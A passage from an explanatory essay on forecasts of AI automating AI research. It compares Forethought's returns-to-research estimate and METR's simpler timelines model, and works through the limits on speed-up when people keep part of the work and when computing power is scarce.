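Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stall. AI might speed up work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster, more than work that is hard to check, such as designing new kinds of model. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training. If AI nearly eliminates the cost of one but can't improve the other, training becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving. Whether AI gets past such a point could depend on taste, since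 someone has to find a good approach to improving the remaining process.

### Forecasts without a separate number for taste

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the returns to software research as a whole. Its key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least initially. The calculation begins once AI can do the research, so it assumes that AI has enough taste.

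METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives a median forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not require AI to develop superhuman research taste. It treats early research taste as part of the planning involved in coding and ignores later improvements in taste. The model does not forecast what happens after AI surpasses human researchers, and METR acknowledges that superhuman taste could make that stage much faster.

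The forecast reaches a date in the early 2030s without relying on a taste-only singularity. This doesn't show that AI can do without taste, because the model is built on the assumption that automation rises smoothly towards 100%, whatever tasks remain. Someone who thinks AI will fail to learn problem selection would expect automation to level off before 100%.

METR's model also makes it possible to calculate the cost of leveling off. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, then:

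speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

| Work left to people | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

In the Swahili project, for example, decisions took 10% of the time. If AI were only 20 times as fast as people at the other 90%, the speed-up would be 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20) ≈ 6.9 instead of 10.

Even that overstates the effect on progress if computing power is scarce. In METR's model, research output is proportional to labor raised to a power of about 0.2, the middle of METR's range. With the same chips, ten times as much effective labor therefore multiplies output by only 10^0.2 ≈ 1.6, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by 2.5. In most of METR's simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035, but this relies heavily on a growing supply of chips. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, doubling taste doubles research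 effort even if a company gets no additional chips, which is why the two models differ so much on the effect of superhuman taste.

The share of work left to people could also change. A research director who now approves every project could instead choose one broad direction a month and let agents make the smaller decisions. If this cut people's share from 10% to 2%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 50 times. But the agents would need enough taste to make those decisions well, and a badly chosen direction would waste a month of every agent's work rather than just the work on one project.
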